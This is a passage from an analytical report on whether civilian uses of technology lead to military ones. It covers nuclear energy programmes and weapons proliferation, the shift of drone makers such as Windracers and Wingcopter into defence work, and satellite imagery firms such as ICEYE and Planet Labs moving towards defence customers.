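From 1954 to 2009, 17 countries sought nuclear weapons. Ten of them had a nuclear energy programme at some point during the attempt, but the energy programme came first only in Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan. Argentina was the only country with a power reactor running before it sought weapons, and scholars disagree about whether it ever intended to build a bomb. France, South Africa, South Korea, Taiwan and North Korea started building power reactors after they had begun weapons programmes.

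Miller compared risks using country-years (one country observed for one year) from 1954 to 2000. The result depends on whether an unfinished reactor counts as an energy programme.

| Definition of an energy programme | Annual chance of starting a weapons programme, with an energy programme | Without one | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A power reactor in operation | 0.17% (592 country-years) | 0.25% (5,606 country-years) | 0.70 |
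| A power reactor in operation or under construction | 0.51% (780 country-years) | 0.20% (5,418 country-years) | 0.10 |

The *p*-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if energy programmes made no difference. Under the broader definition, countries with energy programmes were more than twice as likely to start a weapons programme in a given year. The percentages imply 15 starts in the data. One was in a country with an operating reactor, and three more were in countries still building their first, which is enough to reverse the comparison when those three are included.

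Rich industrial countries are more likely to have reactors and more able to build bombs, so Miller adjusted for wealth and industrial capacity. After adjustment, an energy programme under the broader definition was associated with 40% higher odds of starting a weapons programme, while industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. Of the estimates from nine models, which also used the number of operating reactors as a measure, seven pointed towards lower odds and none was statistically significant at the usual 95% level. The least favourable result, from the simplest model, depended partly on a doubtful case. Iran had stopped work on its reactor during its war with Iraq, when its weapons programme began, and excluding Iran raises the *p*-value from 0.09 to 0.26.

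Energy programmes made no clear difference to whether an attempt succeeded. Of the nine countries that had one while seeking weapons, four got them, as did three of the eight countries without one. This result is fragile too. North Korea briefly had power reactors under construction before its first nuclear test, and counting that as an energy programme raises the success rate for countries with a programme from about 44% to 50% and lowers the rate for those without from about 38% to 29%.

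### Monitoring and dependence

Miller thinks nuclear energy programmes make a bomb technically easier to build but politically harder. Buying foreign equipment gives intelligence agencies more chances to watch a country, and reactors usually come with inspections. In 60 declassified American assessments of weapons programmes, analysts underestimated progress about 15% of the time when the country had an energy programme and about 52% of the time when it did not.

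The assessments were not much more accurate, though. Analysts overestimated the progress of countries with energy programmes 48% of the time, against 15% for the others. Civilian reactors made it harder to hide a weapons programme, but they also made outsiders more suspicious, nearly the opposite of what the trust-building claim predicts. Countries seeking weapons faced American sanctions in 29% of country-years if they had an energy programme, compared with 9% if they did not.

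Sanctions hurt more when a country depends on imported fuel. Sweden's planners had originally wanted their energy programme to also produce plutonium for weapons. By the early 1960s, Sweden was relying on American heavy water, and using it for weapons would have gone against the spirit of its agreement with Washington. The cheaper reactors it was considering would need American enriched uranium, which came with inspections. This dependence gave the United States a way to discourage a Swedish bomb.

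Taiwan faced a similar choice in 1977. At a meeting about American pressure, most officials said Taiwan had to accept the demands because nuclear plants would soon supply half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Taiwan gave up its weapons programme in the late 1970s, as did South Korea, which had also faced the loss of nuclear supplies.

Limits attached to peaceful technology helped stop a military use that the governments of Taiwan and South Korea were seeking. These cases are among the better evidence that a civilian relationship can restrain military use. The restraint came from inspection and dependence and did not require either government to become more trusting, which is consistent with the view that commitments that require a sacrifice matter more than friendly gestures. But both governments also relied on the United States for their security and had other reasons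 to comply, and Miller treats them, along with Sweden and Japan, as easy cases for the argument. France, South Africa, India and Pakistan all got the bomb while they had energy programmes. The United States never threatened France with sanctions, and South Africa's leaders believed that ending their weapons programme would not end the sanctions against their country, because those were also a response to apartheid.

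### Why the studies disagree

Fuhrmann and Miller partly disagree because Fuhrmann counted cooperation agreements and Miller counted nuclear energy programmes. An agreement can cover training, materials or a reactor that is never built. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power without starting to build a power reactor. They include Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria, five of the seven countries that Miller lists as seeking weapons without an energy programme. Including these countries can strengthen the link between agreements and weapons while weakening the link between power reactors and weapons. Some of them may have signed after their interest in weapons began, so the overlap does not show which study is right about causes.

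Only one of the three definitions covers CIRUS, the Indian reactor that produced the plutonium for the best-known diversion of civilian nuclear aid. It counts as peaceful assistance under Fuhrmann's definition. Miller's definition of an energy programme excludes it because it was a research reactor, although India also had power reactors. Kroenig's definition of sensitive assistance excludes it too.

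There are also only 15 starts to analyse, so a finding of no significant difference is weak evidence that there is no difference. A rough calculation from the annual rates, treating country-years as independent, gives a 95% interval for the ratio of risks of about 0.8 to 8 under Miller's broader definition and about 0.1 to 5 under the narrower one. Both intervals include no effect and a doubling of the risk. Miller acknowledges the limited statistical power but points out that most of the estimates are small and negative. That is stronger evidence against a large harmful effect than against a moderate one.

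Countries that receive aid also differ from those that don't. A government that secretly wants a bomb may seek training and reactors because they would help it build one, which makes aid look more dangerous than it is. Suppliers can refuse buyers they suspect of wanting a bomb, which makes aid look safer. In a separate study, Fuhrmann found that countries provide civilian nuclear help to strengthen allies, enemies of their enemies and, if the suppliers are democracies, other democracies. A country that shares an enemy with its supplier may want a bomb because of that enemy. Miller measured reactors a year before each weapons programme, to reduce the chance of mistaking a result of the programme for its cause. But planners can have weapons in mind long before a formal programme exists, as they did in Sweden.

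The American think tank CSIS describes the same difficulty in research on the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which members without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them but keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology. Some governments join because they never wanted a bomb, so membership changes nothing. Others want one but join under pressure, and inspections then hinder them. Researchers cannot tell the two groups apart from the data, because governments that want a bomb have good reason to hide it.

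Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) tried to correct for this by comparing treaty members with non-members that had a similar estimated chance of joining. According to CSIS, they estimated the annual probability of seeking nuclear weapons at 1.14% for members and 6.65% for non-members. Hidden motives could still explain part of the gap, but only a large bias would reverse the result. This is better evidence for enforceable rules than for cooperation alone, because members accept inspection and risk punishment if they break the treaty.

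### What software changes

Nuclear safeguards work like stock-taking. The operator of a plant declares how much nuclear material it holds, and inspectors check the records, take measurements, seal containers and install cameras. At the end of a period, they calculate the material unaccounted for:

*M* = (*B* + *I*) − (*O* + *E*)

Here *B* is the opening stock, *I* is what came in, *O* is what went out, and *E* is the closing stock. If *M* is bigger than measurement error can explain, someone may have removed material. For plutonium, the IAEA uses 8 kg as the approximate amount at which it can no longer rule out that a bomb could be made.

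This method doesn't work for software because copying a file leaves the original in place. If a ministry copies a damage-assessment model from a relief agency's server to a targeting office, an inspector who checks the server will find nothing missing. The inspector would have to know how every copy was being used, including copies on secret military networks.

Parts of nuclear technology are difficult to inspect too. Miller cites work by the physicist Scott Kemp showing that a country with fairly modest technical skills could build gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, without a reactor or an energy programme. Most countries that developed centrifuges on their own did so undetected. Safeguards are weakest for technology that a country can build itself and hide easily, and this includes much software.

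There are also few nuclear suppliers. In 2017 only twelve countries made fuel rods for light water reactors, the most common type, and eleven of them belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A buyer of such a reactor needs fresh fuel for decades, so its suppliers keep some influence. But an army that has downloaded a model can keep using it without the developer's help. The nearest AI equivalent to a fuel contract is a model that the developer runs on its own servers, where it can record requests and cut off a customer.

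Influence over another country's programme does little to prevent military use unless someone wants to use it for that purpose. The United States spent decades trying to stop other countries, including its allies, from building nuclear weapons. Governments have made no comparable effort to stop armies from using AI for supply or intelligence, and many of them buy it themselves. The mechanisms that made a civilian nuclear programme a political obstacle to weapons may therefore be missing for AI.

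The outcomes also differ, since military use of AI is a matter of degree and has no threshold as obvious as a nuclear test. Even in the nuclear case, counting only finished bombs misses some changes in capability. Miller notes that 21 countries developed enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring weapons, and that 15 of them had energy programmes. Such a country may be able to build a bomb at fairly short notice, and may gain bargaining power from that alone. A study of AI that counted only weapons would similarly miss lower degrees of military use.

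Small-scale nuclear aid is probably a closer parallel to relief AI than a power programme is. Miller suggests that energy programmes attract more scrutiny and are far more painful to lose than a minor cooperation agreement, which may explain why studies of smaller forms of aid found a higher risk. A training course or a shared mapping tool leaves the recipient with skills but doesn't make it dependent on the supplier, so relief AI would be more worrying than Miller's results suggest. But a country that wanted to learn reactor engineering in the 1950s had few places to turn, while a defence ministry can now hire an image-analysis company or download a model without taking part in a relief project. Where it can do that, the relief project adds little to its military options.

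## Drones: from aid delivery to the battlefield

Armed forces had drones long before aid agencies did. The US Navy flew pilotless bombers against Japanese positions in 1944, American reconnaissance drones photographed North Vietnam in the 1960s, and in 1971 a drone fired a guided missile in a test. Even so, starting in aid delivery could have helped lead a particular aircraft, company or institution into military use.

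### The arming of the Predator

The Predator, the best-known drone to go from unarmed to armed use, began as a military reconnaissance aircraft. Made by the American company General Atomics, it could circle for about a day while a crew on the ground watched its video. US forces first used it in 1995, over Bosnia, to look for heavy weapons and follow troop movements. During the 1999 war over Kosovo, the US Air Force fitted some Predators with a laser that marks targets for bombs from other aircraft.

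In 2000 the Air Force decided to add missiles to the Predator. In February 2001 a Predator hit a tank with a Hellfire missile in a test, and that October armed Predators went into action over Afghanistan. In about six years, the aircraft had moved from intelligence, the second degree of military use, to weapons, the fourth.

The armed Predator kept nearly everything from the unarmed version, including the airframe, the cameras and the satellite link. That fits the lowered-cost mechanism, since the Air Force had already paid for the platform. The unarmed flights also made missiles more valuable, because an army that can watch a target for hours has a reason to arm the aircraft, one it may not have had when it bought the camera. In autumn 2000 the CIA flew Predators over Afghanistan to look for Osama bin Laden, and analysts thought one of them had probably filmed him, but they had no weapon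 close enough to use.

There is less evidence that the reconnaissance flights wore down objections. The 9/11 Commission described officials still arguing in the summer of 2001 about whether the CIA should fire the missiles and who would give the order. The September 11 attacks led them to settle these questions within days, after six years of unarmed flights had not.

### The humanitarian drone

The largest drones in disaster relief came from the armed forces. The Global Hawk, a US Air Force reconnaissance aircraft that had served in Iraq and Afghanistan, surveyed damage in Haiti after the 2010 earthquake and in the Philippines after a typhoon in 2013. In *The Rise of the Humanitarian Drone*, Sandvik and Lohne (2014) call such transfers a "war dividend". They suggest that military ideas, such as surgical precision and the logic of targeting, may come with the aircraft and shape how aid agencies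 use them. They also argue that the humanitarian drone has political value as a "humanitarian weapon", because presenting drones as a way to save lives can make them more acceptable in a conflict.

Manufacturers had a commercial interest in that acceptance. According to an article in The Cipher Brief, an American security publication, the industry presented drones as tools for relieving crises partly to improve their image with regulators, customers and the public. The main American trade association, AUVSI, had more than 400 member organisations, most of them in defence and security. Its president told a Senate committee that he avoided the word "drone" because it sounded hostile. In a leaked 2011 presentation, the association said its proposals had gone into a House aviation bill, often word for word.

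This is good evidence of what the industry wanted, but weaker evidence that relief work made armed drones acceptable, because the lobbying concerned access to civil airspace and the US government was already buying armed drones. The "war dividend" also describes the Global Hawk better than the small aircraft that did much of the mapping. The Swiss company senseFly made the eBee, a foam drone weighing about 700 grams, and sold it mainly for surveying. In 2013 the non-profit Drone Adventures used eBees in Haiti and found a busy market at risk of flooding in a dry riverbed.

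Aid agencies were slow to adopt drones. In 2016 the Swiss Foundation for Mine Action surveyed people who were already interested in humanitarian drones, and only about one in ten had used them in the field. The Cipher Brief reports that 60% had a positive view of drones in aid work and 22% had a negative one. The critics worried about losing contact with the people they served, being associated with the military, and spending money on expensive toys. Most available drones were too expensive for aid agencies or could not fly for long, and cargo models could not carry anywhere near the tons of supplies a relief operation needs.

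If humanitarian use made drones more acceptable in those years, it did so mostly through publicity. Aid workers had not become used to drones through daily work, and many of those who objected did so because of the military connection. By the test of norms in *Technohybridism*, drones had not become normal in relief work, since agencies still had to justify using them but not going without them.

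### Windracers

Windracers began in 2017 and first flew its ULTRA cargo aircraft in 2019. In May 2020 the aircraft took part in a trial carrying medical supplies to the Isle of Wight for the National Health Service (NHS). The company's other early work was for scientists and postal services, and included survey flights in Antarctica.

Ukraine's armed forces have had the ULTRA since 2023. In January 2026 Mark Farrell, defence sales director at Windracers, said the company had supported them for more than three years, which would put the start of that support within about eleven months of Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Wise reports that the British defence ministry bought the aircraft and donated them to Ukraine as part of a £325 million drone programme. The ULTRA was designed to deliver aid, but Ukraine's forces were using it about two years before it flew aid in Africa.

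The ULTRA's military role has also gone beyond supply and intelligence. *UK's Windracers to establish T&E, MRO facility in Ukraine by January 2027* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that Simon Muderack, the chief executive, confirmed in January 2026 that the aircraft had taken part in "kinetic missions" in Ukraine, which he defined as "when you deliver a payload that is explosive". Flying ammunition to friendly troops would also fit that definition, but he listed resupply separately, so he most likely meant attacks. That puts the ULTRA at the fourth degree of military use, weapons, whereas his earlier statements supported only the second.

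Muderack declined to give details of lethal payloads. Eight days after that interview, Suprun (2026), in *Windracers*, asked Farrell whether the company was considering attack drones, and Farrell answered with general remarks about range, payload and autonomy. Windracers has not disclosed which units fly the aircraft or how many missions involve explosives. It is also not public whether crews or the software release the weapons. The ULTRA can fly between waypoints and drop its load without manual control, so the autopilot that makes it useful for delivering aid to remote places would also make it useful for bombing a fixed position.

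The original design made the change easy. Forces News' *One of a kind?*, a report from the company's factory in Fareham, describes a cargo bay with a floor that crews can swap for different missions. Farrell said that Ukrainian users had asked for missions the company had never flown, and that its engineers had designed, tested and fielded the equipment for them within weeks. Stephen Wright, the founder, told Forces News that changes came nearly every week.

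Some of this work may improve the civilian aircraft. Windracers adds useful changes to its standard product and has improved navigation where an enemy jams satellite signals. A relief agency working near a front line could benefit from this military experience, but it might find it harder to convince people that its aircraft was carrying only medicine.

Windracers had sent dozens of ULTRAs to Ukraine by October 2025. Windracers (2026) announced in April that it would be one of three main suppliers in a £752 million British package that includes 120,000 drones. The company was making ten ULTRAs a month, so they can be only a tiny share of the 120,000. *UK MoD to supply 120,000 UAVs to Ukraine in 2026* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that the company gave no details of the aircraft it was sending. By January 2027, Windracers wants to have built more than 100 ULTRAs and to have a permanent site in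 Ukraine for testing and repair.

### Wingcopter

The German company Wingcopter took much longer to enter defence. Its co-founder Tom Plümmer had worked at a school in West Africa and seen people die because they lacked basic medicines. In 2015 he heard about Jonathan Hesselbarth, who was building long-range drones in his parents' basement, and in 2017 they founded the company with Ansgar Kadura. Their aircraft takes off like a helicopter, then tilts its rotors and flies like an aeroplane. The later Wingcopter 198 can carry up to 5 kg and drop three packages in one flight.

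For years Wingcopter's customers were civilian. In 2020 it flew Covid-19 tests in Scotland for the NHS with Skyports, a drone operator, and Thales, a French company with a large defence business. It later delivered medicines in Malawi with UNICEF and Germany's development agency. The trade association AUVSI, most of whose members worked in defence and security, made Wingcopter a finalist for a humanitarian award in 2020, according to Wingcopter's *All News*. The nomination is a small example of the defence industry drawing attention to relief work, but it does not show that the award helped anyone sell weapons.

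In December 2022 the European Investment Bank, the EU's public lender, invested €40 million in Wingcopter. The bank's *A German drone company revolutionises last mile delivery* presents the investment as a way to bring medicines and goods to remote places, and quotes Plümmer calling military drones "scary and heavy". In 2024 the bank dropped a rule that projects with both civilian and military uses had to expect most of their revenue from civilian ones. This removed a limit on the purpose of projects it could fund at about the time such a limit might have mattered, though it does not show that the bank's money paid for Wingcopter's defence work.

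Investors who put new money into Wingcopter in June 2025 were still backing civilian plans. Wingcopter (2025) said they were persuaded by its progress towards certifying the delivery drone in the United States, Brazil and Japan, and by its move into surveying infrastructure with laser scanners. Surveying brought the company closer to reconnaissance, because a drone that can carry a scanner can carry other sensors.

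Wingcopter's interest in defence appeared in public documents in February 2026. On 9 February the company joined the German parliament's lobby register. Its entry (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026) lists disaster relief and development policy alongside the armed forces and armaments, and puts its lobbying costs for 2025 at between €60,001 and €70,000. Four days later, at the Munich Security Conference, Wingcopter signed a memorandum with TAF Industries, which it described as Ukraine's largest drone maker. Wingcopter's *Build with Ukraine* (2026) announced a planned joint venture to make reconnaissance drones in Germany and a new unit called Wingcopter Security & Defence.

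The partners were still looking for binding orders in April, when they showed their drones at the German chancellor's office. By 24 November they had founded the venture, according to CPM Defence Network's *Wingcopter Security & Defence und TAF Industries* (2026). The German government planned to provide €34 million to support production of the venture's BABKA reconnaissance drones. The money is for several thousand aircraft, according to GAU's *Germany funds Ukrainian reconnaissance UAVs through joint venture* (2026).

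The venture planned to build drones designed by TAF, not the model that had carried medicines in Malawi. TAF also contributes its wartime experience, while Wingcopter provides production facilities and engineers. The venture is not a case of function creep, and a rule limiting the use of the delivery aircraft would not have stopped it. But such a rule could matter for the new defence unit's other work, because the unit also offers Wingcopter's own aircraft for military cargo and reconnaissance.

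Another company would probably have made the BABKA in Germany, since the German company Quantum Systems had already agreed to a similar venture with a different Ukrainian manufacturer. Quantum Systems also began with civilian drones, but IMI, a German anti-militarist research group, reports that the company already had the Pentagon as a customer when it began supplying Ukraine soon after the invasion. Its history suggests that a civilian drone company didn't need a humanitarian past to go into defence.

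### Evacuation drones and weapons makers

Companies that already make weapons are also working on rescue drones. Aviation Week reported in July 2026 that the missile manufacturer MBDA was exploring armed and battlefield-support versions of a heavy-lift evacuation drone that was about to go to Ukraine. MBDA was considering an armed version before the rescue drone had any record that might have reassured people. A month earlier, the company had signed an agreement with Ukrainian Armor to develop drones and weapons for strikes deep behind the front, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian drone maker Skyfall partners with Airbus on defense innovation*.

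BAE Systems, the largest British arms company, presented its T-650 drone in the opposite order, exhibiting an anti-submarine version in 2022 and a casualty-evacuation version in 2024, as EDR Magazine's *CASEVAC* describes. Someone who saw only the 2024 exhibition could have mistaken the drone for a rescue aircraft that might later carry weapons.

Wartime rescues can also depend on military force. Kryzhanivska describes how an Ayu-Dag 6, a six-rotor Ukrainian drone, lifted out a wounded soldier who had spent 491 days at his position. Other units protected the flight with artillery and electronic warfare. The manufacturer's heavy drones had earlier taken humanitarian aid to Oleshky, a town under Russian occupation. An engineer working on lifting power or navigation for such an aircraft may be helping with evacuations, aid deliveries and night bombing raids at the same time.

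### United Nations drones in the Congo

The United Nations began flying its own surveillance drones in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in December 2013. An Italian company supplied and operated the unarmed Falco drones for about $13 million a year. The European Union had sent four surveillance drones to support the UN there in 2006, but one was shot down and another crashed, killing one person. Rwanda, then on the Security Council, objected to the UN's plan in early 2013, and a diplomat warned that Africa should not become a laboratory for foreign intelligence equipment.

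The flights helped with rescue and protection as well as intelligence. In May 2014 a drone crew spotted a sinking boat on Lake Kivu, and peacekeepers pulled survivors from the water. But the drones also collected information on armed groups, which a brigade in the mission had orders to attack.

The mission offered to share the drones with aid organisations, and many refused. In July 2014 thirteen international aid organisations in North Kivu province said they would use the drones only as a last resort. They argued that the flights followed military priorities, so the images might miss the places with the greatest need. They also feared losing access to people who associated the drones with soldiers. The UN's humanitarian coordination office advised aid agencies to use drones only after natural disasters, because in conflicts it was too hard to separate their work from military uses.

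Sharing useful images prompted these organisations to set out their objections together, rather than making them more comfortable with military surveillance. This is closer to the resistance Volokh thought a first use could provoke.

The UN drones remained unarmed, as did those in its later missions in Mali and the Central African Republic. This is some evidence that an institution can keep to a limited use for years, although the limit came from what governments would accept, not from trust that the flights had built. Mali's government later bought armed drones from Turkey and Congo's bought them from China, but neither needed the UN to introduce it to the technology.

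### Frontex and rescue at sea

Frontex, the EU's border agency, justifies its surveillance flights over the Mediterranean partly by saying that they save lives. It began flying a Heron, an Israeli military reconnaissance drone, from Malta in 2021. Border control had been its job from the start, so rescue was an added justification for surveillance, not the agency's first use of it.

In *Airborne Complicity* (2022), Human Rights Watch and the research group Border Forensics examined whether the flights helped Libyan forces intercept migrants and return them to Libya, where many faced detention and abuse. They tracked aircraft using their broadcast position signals, and compared the tracks with interception records, rescue organisations' reports and interviews with survivors. They reconstructed the movements of the drone and several migrant boats on 30 July 2021. They also found that Libyan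 forces tended to intercept more boats on days when Frontex aircraft flew for longer, but that the flights had no clear effect on the death rate.

The correlation alone cannot show that the flights caused the interceptions, because good weather, for instance, brings out more boats and more aircraft. The reconstruction of particular days is stronger evidence because it shows a drone flying to a boat before the Libyan patrol arrives. An earlier investigation by Lighthouse Reports, Der Spiegel and other outlets used similar methods to study Frontex's planes, and found at least twenty interceptions since January 2020 in which a plane had been near the boat beforehand.

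Frontex replied that it doesn't cooperate directly with the Libyan coast guard. It said that when its crews see people in danger, they alert the responsible rescue centres, as maritime law requires, and those centres decide what to do. This is compatible with the investigators' findings. Libya has declared its own search-and-rescue zone, so alerts about boats there go to Libyan authorities, who usually return the people they rescue to Libya. The groups' main complaint is that Frontex could also alert nearby charity rescue ships, but often doesn't.

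The same image and alert can serve both rescue and border enforcement. Purpose limitation would be hard to apply here, since a rule that the data may be used only for rescue would still allow Frontex to send it to the Libyan centre. A rule on who must receive an alert would make more difference.

### Deliveries that stayed civilian

Rwanda has one of the longest-running medical drone services. The American company Zipline began flying blood to hospitals there in October 2016, using small aircraft that drop packages by parachute. Writing in *The Lancet Global Health*, Marie Paul Nisingizwe and colleagues (2022) studied 12,733 orders and found that drone deliveries took about 50 minutes on average, at least 79 minutes less than deliveries by road. The number of blood products that expired before use fell by 67% after a year.

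The Rwandan service has remained medical, but Zipline has worked with armed forces elsewhere. In 2019 it delivered mock blood supplies during military exercises in Australia, in a project with the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit. That is a supply use, the first degree on the scale, and it also serves a medical purpose, treating wounded soldiers. In a larger American contract, announced in November 2025, the State Department offered up to $150 million to expand Zipline's health deliveries in Africa.

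In 2024, Guy's and St Thomas' hospitals in London began a trial using drones to carry blood samples between them. A flight took about two minutes, while a van or motorcycle could take more than half an hour. Apian, a company founded by NHS doctors, ran the service with Wing, the drone business of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

Earlier British trials show that a delivery service can stay civilian even when its supplier takes on military work. The Isle of Wight flights used Windracers' aircraft and the Scottish ones used Wingcopter's. Both companies now work for Ukraine's war effort, but neither trial became a military programme. Any count of such cases would therefore depend on whether it tracked the service, the aircraft or the company. Both trials would look like steps towards war if it tracked the company, but not if it tracked the service.

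The eBee drone mapped flood risks in Haiti in 2013. It continued as a civilian surveying tool, but in 2021 senseFly launched a version for military mapping, the eBee TAC.

### How much the invasion explains

Some companies had military ties before Russia's full-scale invasion, so the war can't explain the whole pattern.

| Company | Earlier civilian use | Military involvement before February 2022 | Military involvement afterwards |
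|---|---|---|---|
| Zipline | Blood deliveries from 2016 | Supply exercises in 2019 | None among the contracts described here |
| senseFly | Surveying and disaster mapping | Military mapping version in 2021 | Same product line |
| Quantum Systems | Civilian drones | The Pentagon as a customer | Reconnaissance drones for Ukraine |
| Windracers | Cargo and medical trials | None known | Supply, intelligence and explosive payloads in Ukraine |
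| Wingcopter | Medical deliveries and surveying | Thales as a partner in a civilian trial | Defence unit and joint venture in 2026 |

The war's influence is clearest for Windracers. Ukraine needed long-range aircraft, a British government programme paid for them, and the ULTRA was available. The move to military use took less than a year after the invasion, which left little time for habits or attitudes to shift. The Royal Navy was also interested, and in 2023 an ULTRA landed on the aircraft carrier HMS Prince of Wales as part of a heavy-lift project. Without the invasion, the aircraft might still have supplied ships, but it seems less likely that anyone would have asked Windracers to carry explosives so soon.

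The invasion explains less of the timing for Wingcopter, which announced its defence unit four years later. Germany relaxed its borrowing limits for defence in March 2025, and Ukraine was looking for factories beyond the reach of Russian missiles. Wingcopter was still working towards the approvals it needed for widespread commercial deliveries. These conditions gave a company with spare manufacturing skill a reason to look for defence work, whatever it had made before. Normalisation could also have contributed over those four years. Plümmer, who had once set Wingcopter apart from military drones, now spoke of supporting "Ukraine's fight for freedom". That change could reflect the war more than any familiarity that grew from delivering medicine.

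Unlike Windracers, the other two main suppliers in Britain's 2026 package did not begin in humanitarian work. Tekever had built its drone business largely on maritime surveillance, and Malloy Aeronautics, which BAE Systems later bought, had started out trying to build a flying motorcycle. Three companies are too few to estimate a rate, but they suggest that Britain wanted a drone that worked and a factory that could deliver it.

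## Satellite imagery: from environmental and relief work to defence

Satellites, like drones, served armed forces first. In August 1960 the United States recovered its first photographs from Corona, a secret programme whose satellites dropped capsules of film. Analysts used the photographs to count Soviet missiles and bombers. NASA's Landsat, the first civilian programme to map land from orbit, began in 1972. Its early images showed nothing smaller than about 80 metres across, which was enough to map forests and wheat fields but not to identify aircraft or lorries.

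Private American companies have needed a government licence to photograph the Earth since 1992, according to *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review. By the end of the 1990s they were selling images with a resolution of about one metre, and governments soon became the main buyers. In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, the Pentagon bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country at high resolution. In 2010 a US intelligence agency signed contracts worth up to $7.3 billion with two imagery companies, which later merged and now trade as Vantor. Vantor's predecessor also gave away images after disasters, and researchers used them to build xBD, a dataset for training software to grade damage to buildings.

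Environmental and relief work therefore can't have introduced armies to satellite images. It may still have shaped what some companies could sell to armies, and sharing images after disasters may have built trust between governments.

### ICEYE: from sea ice to the German army

ICEYE began at Aalto University in Finland, where Rafal Modrzewski and Pekka Laurila had worked on a small satellite as students. They founded the company in 2014, and their first idea was to help ships find routes through Arctic sea ice, where ordinary cameras can't see through the darkness and cloud. A radar satellite sends out its own microwave pulses and records the echoes, so it works at night, and the waves are long enough to pass through cloud and smoke. Synthetic aperture radar combines echoes from many points along the satellite's orbit to get detail that would otherwise require an antenna too big to launch.

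Canada had been mapping sea ice with radar satellites since the 1990s. ICEYE made them smaller. Its first satellite, launched in 2018, weighed less than 100 kg, so the company could afford to launch many and image the same place more often. It later sold flood maps to insurers and disaster agencies.

In August 2022, six months into Russia's full-scale invasion, a charity run by the Ukrainian television presenter Serhiy Prytula bought the services of an ICEYE satellite for Ukraine's armed forces. The public had donated the money to buy armed drones, but the Turkish manufacturer supplied them free.

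The German armed forces placed a much larger order in December 2025. ICEYE (2025) put its value at about €1.7 billion including tax, or roughly €340 million a year, for radar images from the end of 2025 to the end of 2030. The supplier is a joint venture between ICEYE and Rheinmetall, Germany's largest arms maker. Felstead (2025) reported in *ICEYE and Rheinmetall win major contract* that the partners had formally set it up only a month earlier. The venture will build its own satellites, give the German forces exclusive access to them and use AI to interpret the images. The main purpose is to protect NATO's eastern flank and a German brigade in Lithuania.

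That is intelligence, the second degree of military use. However, Modrzewski called such satellites "a tactical instrument", which suggests a use close to the fighting that could extend to target selection, the third degree.

The founders, the radar and the experience of building small satellites carried over from the civilian business. The images became far sharper. ICEYE's first satellite had a resolution of about 10 metres, so an eight-metre lorry would have filled less than one pixel. At the 16 cm ICEYE now advertises, the same lorry is 50 pixels long. Steering a ship around ice doesn't require that much detail, so customers with other purposes probably drove much of the improvement. Restricting what the early ice images could be used for would have made no difference, because the German forces are getting new satellites and data.

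Germany would have had radar reconnaissance without ICEYE, since its armed forces launched the first of their own SAR-Lupe radar satellites in 2006. Capella Space, an American company with no background in sea-ice monitoring, also sells radar images from small satellites to the US military. ICEYE's civilian start may have made frequent images cheaper for the German forces, but it did not give them a new kind of capability. The timing fits the war and Germany's relaxed borrowing limits better than a slow change in attitudes, since ICEYE's satellites were serving an army within five years of the first launch.

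### Planet Labs and its customers

Three NASA scientists founded Planet Labs in 2010 to photograph all the world's land every day with small, cheap satellites, so that people could see forests being cleared, crops failing and disasters unfolding. By 2021 about 180 satellites were doing this at a resolution of 3 to 4 metres. Each one photographed a strip of ground, and the Earth's rotation brought the neighbouring strip under the next satellite. Another 21 satellites could take sharper pictures of chosen places.

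The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency gave Planet a $20 million contract in 2016, three years after the company launched its first satellites. Planet did not always emphasise its defence work. Its chief executive, Will Marshall, talked about farming, online maps and disaster response in a television interview with Yahoo Finance (2021), shortly after the company announced that it would go public. The interviewer brought up defence, saying that agriculture, civil government and defence together made up about 69% of the business. Four months later, in Planet Labs' *Virtual Investor Day* (2021), Marshall named defence and intelligence as one of four established markets, alongside agriculture, civil government and mapping. He said that Planet's daily scan helped governments find new threats, and that its images had helped a German state respond to floods and California to wildfires.

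Planet's business model makes it easy to serve both kinds of customer. Marshall explained that the company sells each image many times and that a second or third sale costs it very little. An image taken for a farmer can also go to an intelligence agency. This is close to the lowered-cost mechanism, in which someone has already paid for the platform. Defence contracts also help pay for satellites that photograph forests and floods.

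Planet's financial year ends on 31 January, so its fiscal 2026 is mostly calendar 2025.

| Period | Total revenue | Share from defence and intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2021 | $113 million | Part of the 69% it shared with agriculture and civil government |
| Fiscal 2025 | $244 million | Half at most |
| Fiscal 2026 | $308 million | A reported 59% |
| February to April 2026 | $94 million | About 65% |

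Planet Labs' *Planet Reports Financial Results for Fourth Quarter and Full Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) gives the total revenue for fiscal 2026, and the 59% from defence and intelligence comes to about $182 million. According to CJR, that work had grown by more than 50% in a year, so it brought in at most about $121 million in fiscal 2025. Revenue from all other customers therefore grew by about 2% at most, and defence supplied nearly all of Planet's growth. The shift had already begun in fiscal 2025, when defence and intelligence revenue rose by more than 20%, as managers said in Planet Labs' *PL Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, while total revenue rose by 11%.

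The 65% for early 2026 is an estimate. Altagrove's *Planet reports 42% increase in Q1 revenue* (2026) gives $94.2 million as the defence figure, but this must be the total for the quarter. Adding the $17 million from commercial customers and $16 million from civil governments would bring revenue to more than $127 million, and Planet later called $116.1 million a record. Subtracting those two amounts from $94.2 million leaves about $61 million for defence.

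The record came in the quarter to the end of July 2026, when revenue was 58% higher than a year before, according to Planet Labs' *Planet Reports Financial Results for Second Quarter of Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Marshall highlighted the handover of a satellite to the Swedish armed forces. Planet also continued its civilian work, signing a contract with Rwanda's space agency that covers farming, planning and disaster response.

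Marshall attributed the demand to geopolitics and said European governments want satellites under their own control. That explains the timing better than growing familiarity with crop imagery does. Some products have also moved from defence to civilian customers. Planet's finance chief, Ashley Johnson, told investors that monitoring services first developed for defence and intelligence were opening up commercial uses, such as tracking economic change.

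### The 2026 restriction on Middle East images

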